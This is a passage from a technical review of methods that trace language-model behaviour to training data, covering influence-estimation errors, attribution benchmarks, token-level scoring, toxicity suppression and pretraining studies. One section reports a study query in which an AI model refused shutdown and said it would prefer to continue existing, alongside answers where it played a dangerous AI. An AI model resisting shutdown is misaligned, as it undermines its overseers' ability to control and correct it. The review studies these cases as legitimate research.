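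Errors in influence estimates fall into three kinds. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the real one, it may approximate the right procedure badly, or rounding and randomness in the computation may change the result. The third kind was small. The most important error of the first kind came from the optimiser. Existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Removing an example therefore affects later updates through both averages as well as through the parameters.

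Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows all three. It improved the rank correlation with the measured effects in every setting they tested, including these:

| Model and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, same data | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
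| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, same data | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For GPT-2, accounting for the actual optimiser nearly doubled the correlation. But even the corrected formula did poorly on Llama at the higher learning rate. Most of the remaining error comes from assuming that the model responds linearly to removing an example. A higher learning rate makes this assumption less accurate at each step, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. In small image classifiers, estimates were almost perfect for examples near the end of training but much worse for early ones.

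That is discouraging for pretraining, where millions of steps may follow an exposure. It also means that looking further ahead isn't always better. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training images for a small classifier, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, while looking 25 steps ahead worked best at 0.0001. They also derived a warning signal that requires no retraining and, in image classifiers, correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual error for each example.

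An influence estimate can be useful even if its values are wrong. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that TRAK introduces substantial error by simplifying the network into a linear model, but still separates highly influential examples from those with little influence. TRAK can lose this distinction if it compresses the gradients too much. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

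### The verdict changes with the task

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on several tasks in one benchmark, *DATE-LM*. To test whether the methods could find unsafe examples, they mixed fewer than 100 into 10,000 ordinary conversations. They scored each method's ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.01.

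On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, a plain gradient product scored 0.550 and EK-FAC 0.609. Rescaling the gradients to length one helped more, raising the score to 0.686, and representation similarity reached 0.759. All four scores are far above chance, even though unsafe examples were much rarer than in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Because rescaling helped, long gradients may explain part of the earlier failure. Jiao and colleagues also scored each training example against a set of unsafe references instead of a single query, which may have averaged out some errors.

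Then they added safe refusals of dangerous requests to the ordinary data. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite response. EK-FAC's score fell to 0.334 and representation similarity's to 0.597. The score of WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A classifier is the better tool for someone who only wants to delete unsafe text, but it can't identify which examples caused the model's behaviour.

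The ranking was different for facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a method could not succeed just by matching words. They then measured recall at 50, the share of supporting texts among the 50 top-ranked examples:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
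| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient similarity, rescaled | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

When the word overlap was reduced, the gradient methods beat BM25 in all but one case. On the largest model, however, the best gradient method by this measure scored only 0.001 higher than representation similarity, and the plain gradient product did worse than BM25. In earlier benchmarks that left the names unchanged, simple search often did better than attribution. TrackStar's developers had also found that BM25 was better at retrieving passages that state a fact.

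No method had a large advantage for choosing training data. In the pretraining task, at the earlier of two checkpoints, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 46.7% with random data and at most 47.8% with selected data. At the later checkpoint, a classifier that rates educational value did best. In instruction tuning, gradient-based selection was no better than random selection on average, though it required about 11 times as much computation.

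### Influence and shared words

If influence methods mostly found texts that share words with the query, BM25 could replace them with far less computation. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents by influence and by similarity for 100 queries. For OLMo 2 1B, the top 100 documents from EK-FAC and BM25 had 11 in common on average. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1 on average, so the agreement is well above chance, but most of the documents differ.

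For one query about opening locked doors, BM25's third-ranked document was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects. EK-FAC ranked that document 9,772nd. More generally, 34% of BM25's top 100 documents were in EK-FAC's top 1,000, and 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 were in BM25's top 1,000.

The overlap with BM25 was about 1% with plain gradients and 11% with EK-FAC. The increase might mean that better estimates remove irrelevant documents, leaving more of the texts a search engine would find. But Anders and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, and agreement with BM25 doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. They also ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so a document that made the answer less likely could rank as highly as one that made it more likely.

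Using word search to choose candidates before calculating influence, as Grosse and colleagues did for some of their searches, risks missing influential documents. When Anders and colleagues used BM25, a word-search method, to distinguish EK-FAC's top documents from random ones, the area under the curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A BM25 filter would therefore discard many documents that EK-FAC scores as influential.

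### Different targets have different right answers

The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Suppose ten documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. In a test of fact retrieval, a method gets a perfect score if it ranks these ten first. But if the ten are interchangeable, removing any one of them changes little, so a method that predicts the leave-one-out effect should give each a score near zero.

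The test by Sindlinger and colleagues uses retraining to show that a group of examples mattered, but not to rank the examples within it. The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about retraining, but it takes hundreds of runs. Deng and colleagues use less compute by leaving an example out of a single training step, but this measures only the example's effect at that step. Even if influence estimates correlate highly with these single-step effects, the top-ranked text may not state the fact in the query, and deleting it from the corpus may not change the answer.

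Tests with planted data use yet another standard. Together, the dangerous examples caused the loss of safety, but that doesn't establish which one contributed most to a particular answer. In the emotion task, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples would express the same emotion as the query. They also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. Those chosen by representation similarity worked better as training data, but this doesn't show that they caused the original model's answers.

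A more direct test is to remove the selected examples and retrain the model. When Jiao and colleagues removed the examples that attribution methods had ranked highest for a set of facts, the model's factual answers changed more than when they removed the examples chosen by the baselines. They also produced a safer model by removing the 30 examples that one gradient method had ranked as most likely to be unsafe. A method can thus identify a group of examples worth removing even if it can't reliably estimate how much each one mattered.

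## Which parts of a document carry its influence

Most attribution methods give each document a single score, even though a fact that a model learns from a document may take up only five of its several hundred words. Researchers can get more detail by splitting the gradients behind the score by token.

### Splitting a score among tokens

Each layer of a model applies the same table of weights at every position in a text. As in K-FAC, the gradient for a weight at one position is an input a times an error signal δ. The gradient for the whole text adds up these products over all positions t:

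gradient for the weight from input i to output j = Σ_t a_t,i × δ_t,j

A document's influence score is a dot product with its gradient. Because that gradient is a sum over token positions, the document's score is the sum of token-level scores, one for each position.

In the two-parameter model used earlier, the example z had the gradient (2, 1) and a score of −1.5. Suppose that z is a text of three tokens:

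| Token | Contribution to the gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0) | +1.0 |
| Second | (−2, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Third | (0, 0.5) | −1.0 |
| Whole text | (2, 1) | −1.5 |

The text is harmful for the query, but its first token is helpful.

A document's influence can be split among its tokens in two ways. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gradient by position. The error signal at a position includes the losses on later tokens, because the model uses that position as context for them. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss instead, so a token's score covers only what the model learns from predicting that token. Both sets of scores add up to the same total, but they can differ a lot for a word that mainly helps the model predict what follows, such as a name.

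Neither kind of score measures the effect of deleting the token, because deletion would also change the context for later tokens. Grosse and colleagues give this caveat, and Yu and colleagues repeat it.

### Invented facts with a known source

Earlier benchmarks have produced conflicting results on whether gradient methods beat word search, and they differ in training text, queries and task all at once. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary one property of the data at a time.

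They used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts. In one task, each made-up function has a fixed output, so f7 returns v7 for any input. Both names are new tokens, so neither appeared in the pretraining data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials and test suites. The queries, such as "The output of f7(67) is", use a phrasing that never appears in those documents.

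In the other task, invented rules sort objects into two queues. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. Each query describes a new item, such as a valise, with a new combination of properties.

If there are N documents about a fact, a perfect method ranks all of them in the first N places. Recall is the share that it actually puts there, and a random ranking gets about 0.02. For 50 functions, the results were as follows:

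| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for every document, a single line worded exactly like the queries, with the same answer but about a different function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less and EK-FAC's to 0.06 on average, while BM25 still averaged 0.96. On the routing rules, EK-FAC was the best gradient method but averaged only 0.19.

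Besides redundancy, recall may have fallen because the models saw each document fewer times. Yu and colleagues trained every model without distractors for about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50. TRAK's steep drop also depends on how much it compresses the gradients. When it kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. The number of facts generally affected recall less than the number of documents per fact, though going from 50 to 100 facts cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22 when each fact had ten documents.

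### Dilution

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to dilution. A document about a function has around 240 tokens, and only a few of them show what the function returns. Suppose five tokens each score 2 and the others have random scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. The five useful tokens add 10 to the document's total, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of almost 8, so about one unrelated document in ten would score above 10 by chance.

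Keeping only the ten highest token scores in each document removes most of this noise if the useful tokens are among those ten, but with the usual loss they often aren't.

### Why confident tokens disappear

The usual loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, also called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), when they calculate influence. The slopes of the two losses with respect to p are

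cross-entropy: −1/p

negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

The first slope is the second multiplied by 1 − p. To get the gradient for the parameters, multiply either slope by the gradient of p itself, which is the same in both cases. Therefore

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model already predicts well. When the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, only 1% of the log-odds gradient is left, compared with 50% at a probability of 0.5. If two such tokens have log-odds gradients of the same length, the cross-entropy gradient of the less certain one is fifty times as long.

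A model that has learned what f7 returns will usually also predict "v7" confidently in the training documents. The tokens it learned the fact from then contribute almost nothing to those documents' influence scores.

Cross-entropy is accurate for these tokens, since one more training step on them would change the model very little. But fact tracing is meant to find the earlier exposures that made the model so confident. Changing the loss therefore measures a different kind of influence, and isn't just a more accurate way to measure the same one.

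This table gives the average recall over different numbers of documents per fact:

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, gradient product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, gradient product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
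| With distractors, TrackStar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Routing rules, gradient product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across all three tasks, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one routing document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to queue names instead, and the document rose to 12th.

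Distractors cause trouble partly because they have only about 12 tokens each, so averaging over tokens dilutes their scores much less than those of full documents. With the log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the gradient product's recall from 0.05 to 0.85 without discarding any tokens. TrackStar didn't recover, possibly because its rescaling favours short texts, but Yu and colleagues haven't confirmed this.

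Even with both changes, the gradient methods did no better than BM25 on the plain function task and much worse on the routing rules. The benchmark also covers only single-token answers, and fine-tuning damaged the models' general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested.

### A check by retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested whether removing the highest-ranked examples makes a model forget. They used FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark with about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank training examples, and chose 50 facts that a model with 300 million parameters had learned from them. For each method they removed 11,522 examples, then repeated the fine-tuning with eight random seeds. The accuracy on the 50 facts fell by this many percentage points:

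| Method | Published version | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| Gradient product | 7 | 22 |

Changing the loss therefore helped here too. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised or lowered the results by at most six points, probably because these examples are single sentences, so there is less dilution.

Removing every example that the benchmark labels as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing BM25's selection, which contained 76% of those examples, lowered accuracy by 15 points. The log-odds selections contained far fewer of them, but removing these selections lowered accuracy more, partly because they included examples that teach what kind of answer a question takes. Their removal also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points.

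### Suppressing toxic fragments

To stop models from learning toxic language, Coalson and colleagues first tried removing whole documents from a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their average influence on toxic completions, then retrained Pythia-160M without the highest-ranked ones. Removing up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

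One cause was that high-scoring documents contained many ordinary tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". Coalson and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each token's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones.

Some stray tokens in harmless documents also scored high. To avoid selecting them, the researchers ranked documents by how many of their tokens were in the top 1% and how high those tokens scored, then selected tokens from the highest-ranked documents first.

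The third problem was that toxicity usually spans several words, while a high score may fall on just one. They therefore selected the token on either side as well, and stopped when they had 2% of all tokens. Training then used the following loss:

loss = −Σ ln p (other tokens) + Σ ln p (selected tokens)

The selected tokens stay in the text as context, but training now makes them less likely.

The researchers had each model continue every prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1. Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, the average highest score fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. For implicit toxicity, such as stereotyping, the same measures fell by factors of only 2.1 to 2.8. Matlin and colleagues cite a reduction of 4 to 10 times for both kinds, which overstates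 the result for implicit toxicity.

Choosing the right fragments accounts for only part of the reduction in toxicity. In the model with 410 million parameters, average maximum toxicity was 0.57 after ordinary training. It was 0.36 when a toxicity classifier chose whole documents to replace, 0.30 when training ignored the selected tokens, and 0.14 when training penalised them. The penalty trains the model to avoid this text, rather than just preventing the text from influencing it.

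The models still became less fluent. Perplexity rose by 4% in the smallest model, and by 19% and 29% in the two models with about a billion parameters. Coalson and colleagues suspect this is because the larger models had too little training data. When they applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and the average maximum toxicity still fell by a factor of at least 3.

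Using the smallest model to select tokens for the larger ones also gave similar results, and it cut the time needed to score a billion tokens on one GPU from 145 hours to 7.5. Matlin and colleagues caution that the experiments reused tokens selected from a single body of text. The experiments don't show whether the approach would work on new text or outperform a lightweight token classifier given the same total computation.

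### Choosing which tokens to learn

Developers can also select tokens without estimating influence. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on individual tokens. The loss fell markedly on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen maths text and gave each token a score:

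excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under the reference model

If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the token's score is its excess loss, 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The score is close to zero when both models give the token similar probabilities, whether high or low. The current model still processes the whole text, but training counts only the loss on the highest-scoring tokens.

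With 60% of the tokens, the small model averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine maths benchmarks, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. With 70% of the tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. However, the selection drew on the curated maths text through the reference model, while the ordinary training runs did not use that text. In experiments without high-quality reference data, the average gain was at most 3.3%.

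Selecting tokens by excess loss drops many of the same tokens that the log-odds correction restores. The model has almost nothing left to learn from a token it predicts with 99% confidence, so a developer choosing what to train on next can skip it. But earlier training on that token may be why the model can state a fact, so someone tracing the fact needs to find it.

### When the fragment is the right unit

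Matlin and colleagues recommend matching the unit of attribution to the unit of intervention. A developer who can only keep or delete whole documents needs to know the effect of each document, including its useful parts. If the developer can change the loss on individual tokens, they can act on smaller units, which makes sense when a behaviour depends on a few words, such as a stated fact or an insult. But the relevant fragment is sometimes longer. In CATT, the best number of tokens to keep was larger for the routing rules than for the functions.

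Style appears to be spread even more widely. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model towards and away from a text it had generated, then ranked the training passages by how the loss on each changed. The method works for passages of any length. To test the rankings, they trained the model for one step on the highest-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the generated text's probability.

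For factual text, the change in probability was largest with a single passage, at 134%, and was 77% with twenty. For literary text, it grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with twenty. The models were small, and even random passages changed the probability of the literary texts by 43% to 54%. Still, the pattern suggests that many passages contribute to a style. If so, a group of documents is a better unit than a single document or a fragment of one.

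## What influence estimates show about pretraining

The number of passages that contribute to an answer is also a clue to how the model produced it. If a handful of texts account for nearly all the influence, the model might be reciting them. It is more likely to be combining what the texts have in common if thousands of them each contribute a little.

Researchers have looked into this by ranking pretraining text by its estimated influence. Grosse and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with mathematical ones. TrackStar's developers traced facts through a whole training corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked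 for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without showing it. Only this last study, which used the smallest models, removed highly ranked pretraining text and retrained:

| Study | Parameters | Text scored | Queries | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences | Selected prompts, many from chats with an AI assistant | No retraining |
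| Ruis and colleagues | 7 and 35 billion | 5 million sequences | 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model | Retraining on fine-tuning data only |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* | 154 million to 8 billion | All 365 million examples | Facts | Further training on the retrieved text |
| Dai and colleagues | 67 million | All 2.4 million sentences | Sentence pairs for 15 grammatical phenomena | Removal and retraining from scratch |

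### How concentrated influence is

Grosse and colleagues found that, for most queries, the highest influence scores followed a power law, so extreme scores were rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The top 1% therefore made up most of the influence only at the upper end of this range, although Anthropic summarized the work as showing that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence.

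Even 1% of the sequences in such a search is at least 50,000 texts, and no single text dominated. A score of 1 means adding a copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for the eight queries Grosse and colleagues plotted. The answers contained much more than 1 nat of information, so each must have drawn on many texts.

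Apart from famous quotations, the researchers found no clear case in which the assistant had copied a sentence from its training data. To check that their method could detect copying, they tested six well-known passages, and the highest-ranked sequences always contained the passage. The scores could still be tiny. A book review that quoted the full opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, probably because the model already knew the line so well that another copy would make little difference.

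The percentages are rough because they leave out negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower an answer's probability roughly at random, most of these effects cancel out, and counting only the positive ones makes influence look more widely spread than it is. The general picture still fits the insertion experiments, in which one exposure had a small effect and the effects of many exposures added up.

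### From shared words to shared themes

In one query, the assistant refused to be shut down and wrote that it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short runs of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli coalition government that had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a crew has to leave the ship's computer behind, and the second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

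The pattern was similar for a word problem about selling hair clips. One of the top texts for the smallest model was a legal document about clips that hold up an elevator, while the top texts for the largest model worked through other math problems. To measure influence across languages, Grosse and colleagues translated two queries into Korean and Turkish, then scored the English sequences that had ranked highest for the original queries. Those sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

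Simple facts were an exception. For a sentence about how economists measure inflation, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size.

Later papers summarise these results in opposite ways. Sindlinger and colleagues write that surface features, rather than meaning, drive the scores, whereas Ruis and colleagues write that larger models rely on more abstractly related text. The first summary fits the smallest model and the second fits the largest. The models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained were less than half the size of the smallest one here, so their influence scores may also reflect surface features more than meaning.

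The evidence for the trend consists mostly of selected examples. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences in which a few tokens carried nearly all the influence, because these often looked irrelevant. The researchers don't know whether such sequences are errors or real influences. Leaving them out could make the remaining texts look more thematic, although the same filter was applied to the smallest model. Paid workers read the top sequences for seven queries and found most of them relevant, but this isn't evidence that the sequences affected the model.

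Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models studied, which had only been pretrained. The rankings therefore concern why a pretrained model might be able to give such an answer, rather than why the assistant gave it.

For two of the answers in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, the most influential sequences in the largest model were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model was imitating its training text, and as weak evidence against sophisticated planning. The evidence against planning is weak because a model might learn to plan from so many texts that none of them would rank highly.

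### The order of the words

One surface pattern persisted in the larger models. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name.

Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, then wrote sentences about it and calculated how much influence each would have. Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the words about the presidency didn't lower it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone.

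Translation showed the same pattern. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages reduced the scores at least tenfold, though in the example they print, the score fell about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

Influence estimates suggest that a model handles words it has read differently from words it has to predict. In "The first President was George Washington", the lower layers would represent the office and the upper layers would produce the name. Reversing the order would swap these roles, so a training step on one order would mostly change parameters that the other order doesn't use.

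This finding rests only on estimates, because the researchers scored the invented sentences but did not train a model on them. The scores could fail to reflect a larger reorganisation during training that lets a model use facts in both directions. A direct test would be to train a model with the reversed sentences in its data and then ask it for the name.

### Looking up a fact and following a procedure

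Ruis and colleagues used Cohere's Command R models. The model got half of the factual questions wrong. The mathematical questions were of types it got right at least 80% of the time: two-step arithmetic for the 7B model, linear equations for the 35B model, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

If a model solves slope questions by a general procedure, the documents that influence one answer should also influence the others, whereas if it looks up each answer, the influential documents should differ. Ruis and colleagues therefore correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between each pair of questions. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 for slope questions but only 0.06 for factual questions. In the 35B model, the average for factual questions was 0.03.

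Similar wording could also produce a correlation, so they added control questions that looked like the real ones but required no reasoning. One, for instance, gave the slope of a line and then asked for it. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope questions. They also counted the pairs of mathematical questions of the same type whose correlation was higher than any between that type and an unrelated query:

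| Model and task | Pairs above that level, out of 190 | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, arithmetic | 84 | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 | 0.96 |
| 35B, linear equations | 34 | 0.95 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. Layout also affects the correlation for slope problems. Two slope answers that followed the same steps and gave the same result had a correlation of only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. The evidence for shared procedures is therefore good for slopes, reasonable for arithmetic and poor for equations.

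The researchers also searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answers. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model, which had more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. (They give the first figure as 7.4%, although two out of 40 is 5%.)

This contrast is partly due to the choice of questions. Few documents would give the slope of the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25), so its absence from the top 500 means little. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample and found, outside the top 500, results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps. The arithmetic steps are more informative because statements like "7 − 4 = 3" were in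 the sample but did not rank highly.

Many of the top documents explained or carried out a calculation similar to the one in the question. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the 7B model and all 20 for the 35B model. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line.

Code was common among the documents with the most positive scores, but also among those with the most negative, and it also ranked highly for the control questions. The rankings therefore don't show that adding more code would improve a model's reasoning.

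Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. This fits the idea that reasoning draws on many documents. But in the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suspect noise may be responsible, and in the most extreme case the top document was unrelated to the question.

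The sample could also be misleading. If mathematical answers depended on a few rare documents, a random sample would probably miss them, leaving only documents with low scores. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the top documents were relevant and simple subtraction is not a rare subject, but they can't rule it out without scoring the whole corpus.

Their retraining tests support the scoring method but not the conclusions about pretraining, because nobody repeated the pretraining without the pages about slopes. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated this without the 2,000 examples that EK-FAC had ranked as most helpful. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples and 43% after removing 2,000 chosen by a plain gradient product.

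*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides some indirect support by adding data. Language models learned better from ordinary text, code or mathematics if they had first trained on abstract data generated by algorithms. So models can benefit from training on procedures without any factual content. Because the data were artificial, the experiment doesn't show which web documents have this effect.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

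TrackStar avoided the sampling problem by scoring every example in the models' pretraining data, the 160 billion tokens of web text in English C4. BM25 was still better at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's top-ranked passages changed the model more than training on BM25's.

These results are compatible. For the query "The capital of Poland is", a search engine would rank the sentence "Warsaw, the capital of Poland, lies on the Vistula" highly because it contains the fact and nearly all the query's words. But "Warsaw" comes before "Poland" in that sentence, and if Grosse and colleagues are right about word order, training on it may do little to help a model complete the query.

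Training on "The capital of Hungary is Budapest" may help a model complete "The capital of Poland is" more than training on a text that states the answer. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to the next word being a city and 50% to other continuations, such as "a" or "located". Warsaw gets 40% of the probability for cities, which is 20% overall. If training on the Hungarian sentence raises the probability for cities to 60% without changing their relative chances, Warsaw rises to 24%. The model has learned more about the form of the answer without learning anything about Poland.

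A further training step is a real intervention, but it favours gradient methods because they are designed to predict its effect. It also doesn't show what originally taught the model the fact. Removal experiments address that question more directly, and those by Yu and colleagues and by Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that passages stating a fact are only part of what teaches it to a model.

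### Sentences that teach a rule they do not show

Grammar allows a stricter test, because small models can learn a good deal of it and retraining them takes little compute. Dai and colleagues trained five models on sentences from Wikipedia. For each grammatical phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to score how much each training sentence helped the model prefer correct sentences to incorrect ones. They then used hand-written filters to exclude sentences that showed the phenomenon, and called the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, indirect evidence for it.

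Next, they removed these sentences and retrained from the same starting parameters. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on new test pairs fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

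The effect was fairly specific. Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the indirect evidence for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

Many of the sentences in the indirect evidence contained part of the relevant structure. One test requires a model to choose "themselves" over "itself" in a sentence about "patients who can sell some couch". The indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching reflexive but no relative clause between them. For the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, the indirect evidence met more of the filters' structural conditions than random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7.

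In other cases, a sentence counted as indirect evidence only because of how the filter worked. For pairs such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", the filter removed the construction only when it contained nouns from the test. So a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect, although it shows the same rule with a different noun. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

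Sentences that showed the phenomenon made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, partly because only five of the phenomena had 60,000 such sentences in the whole corpus. For those five, removing 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples did less damage than removing the most influential indirect evidence. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because the direct examples weren't chosen for their influence and many others stayed in the corpus.

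The largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had barely learned. The original models answered one kind of question correctly only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In such cases, removal may mainly change how the model responds to the templates used to generate the test sentences.

Despite these limits, Dai and colleagues found helpful sentences without guessing in advance, then confirmed by retraining that the sentences mattered as a group. Earlier filtering experiments could identify such sentences only by testing specific guesses.

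It is unclear how far this carries over to larger models. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that training data tend to affect small and large models in similar ways. Yet the scores that Ruis and colleagues calculated for their two models, both trained on the same data, were almost unrelated. Across 36 shared questions, the correlation averaged 0.02 and was highest, at 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium. The two models may have learned the same things from different documents, or noise in the scores may hide what they have in common. Large groups of documents could still affect both models in similar ways, even if the scores of individual documents do not agree.

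## Tracing unwanted behaviour to fine-tuning examples

Researchers have never tested most influence estimates for pretraining by retraining the model, because repeating a large pretraining run takes too much compute. Fine-tuning datasets often contain only thousands of examples, so researchers can retrain many times. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on subsets of 5,900 examples, with twelve runs for every subset in their filtering tests.

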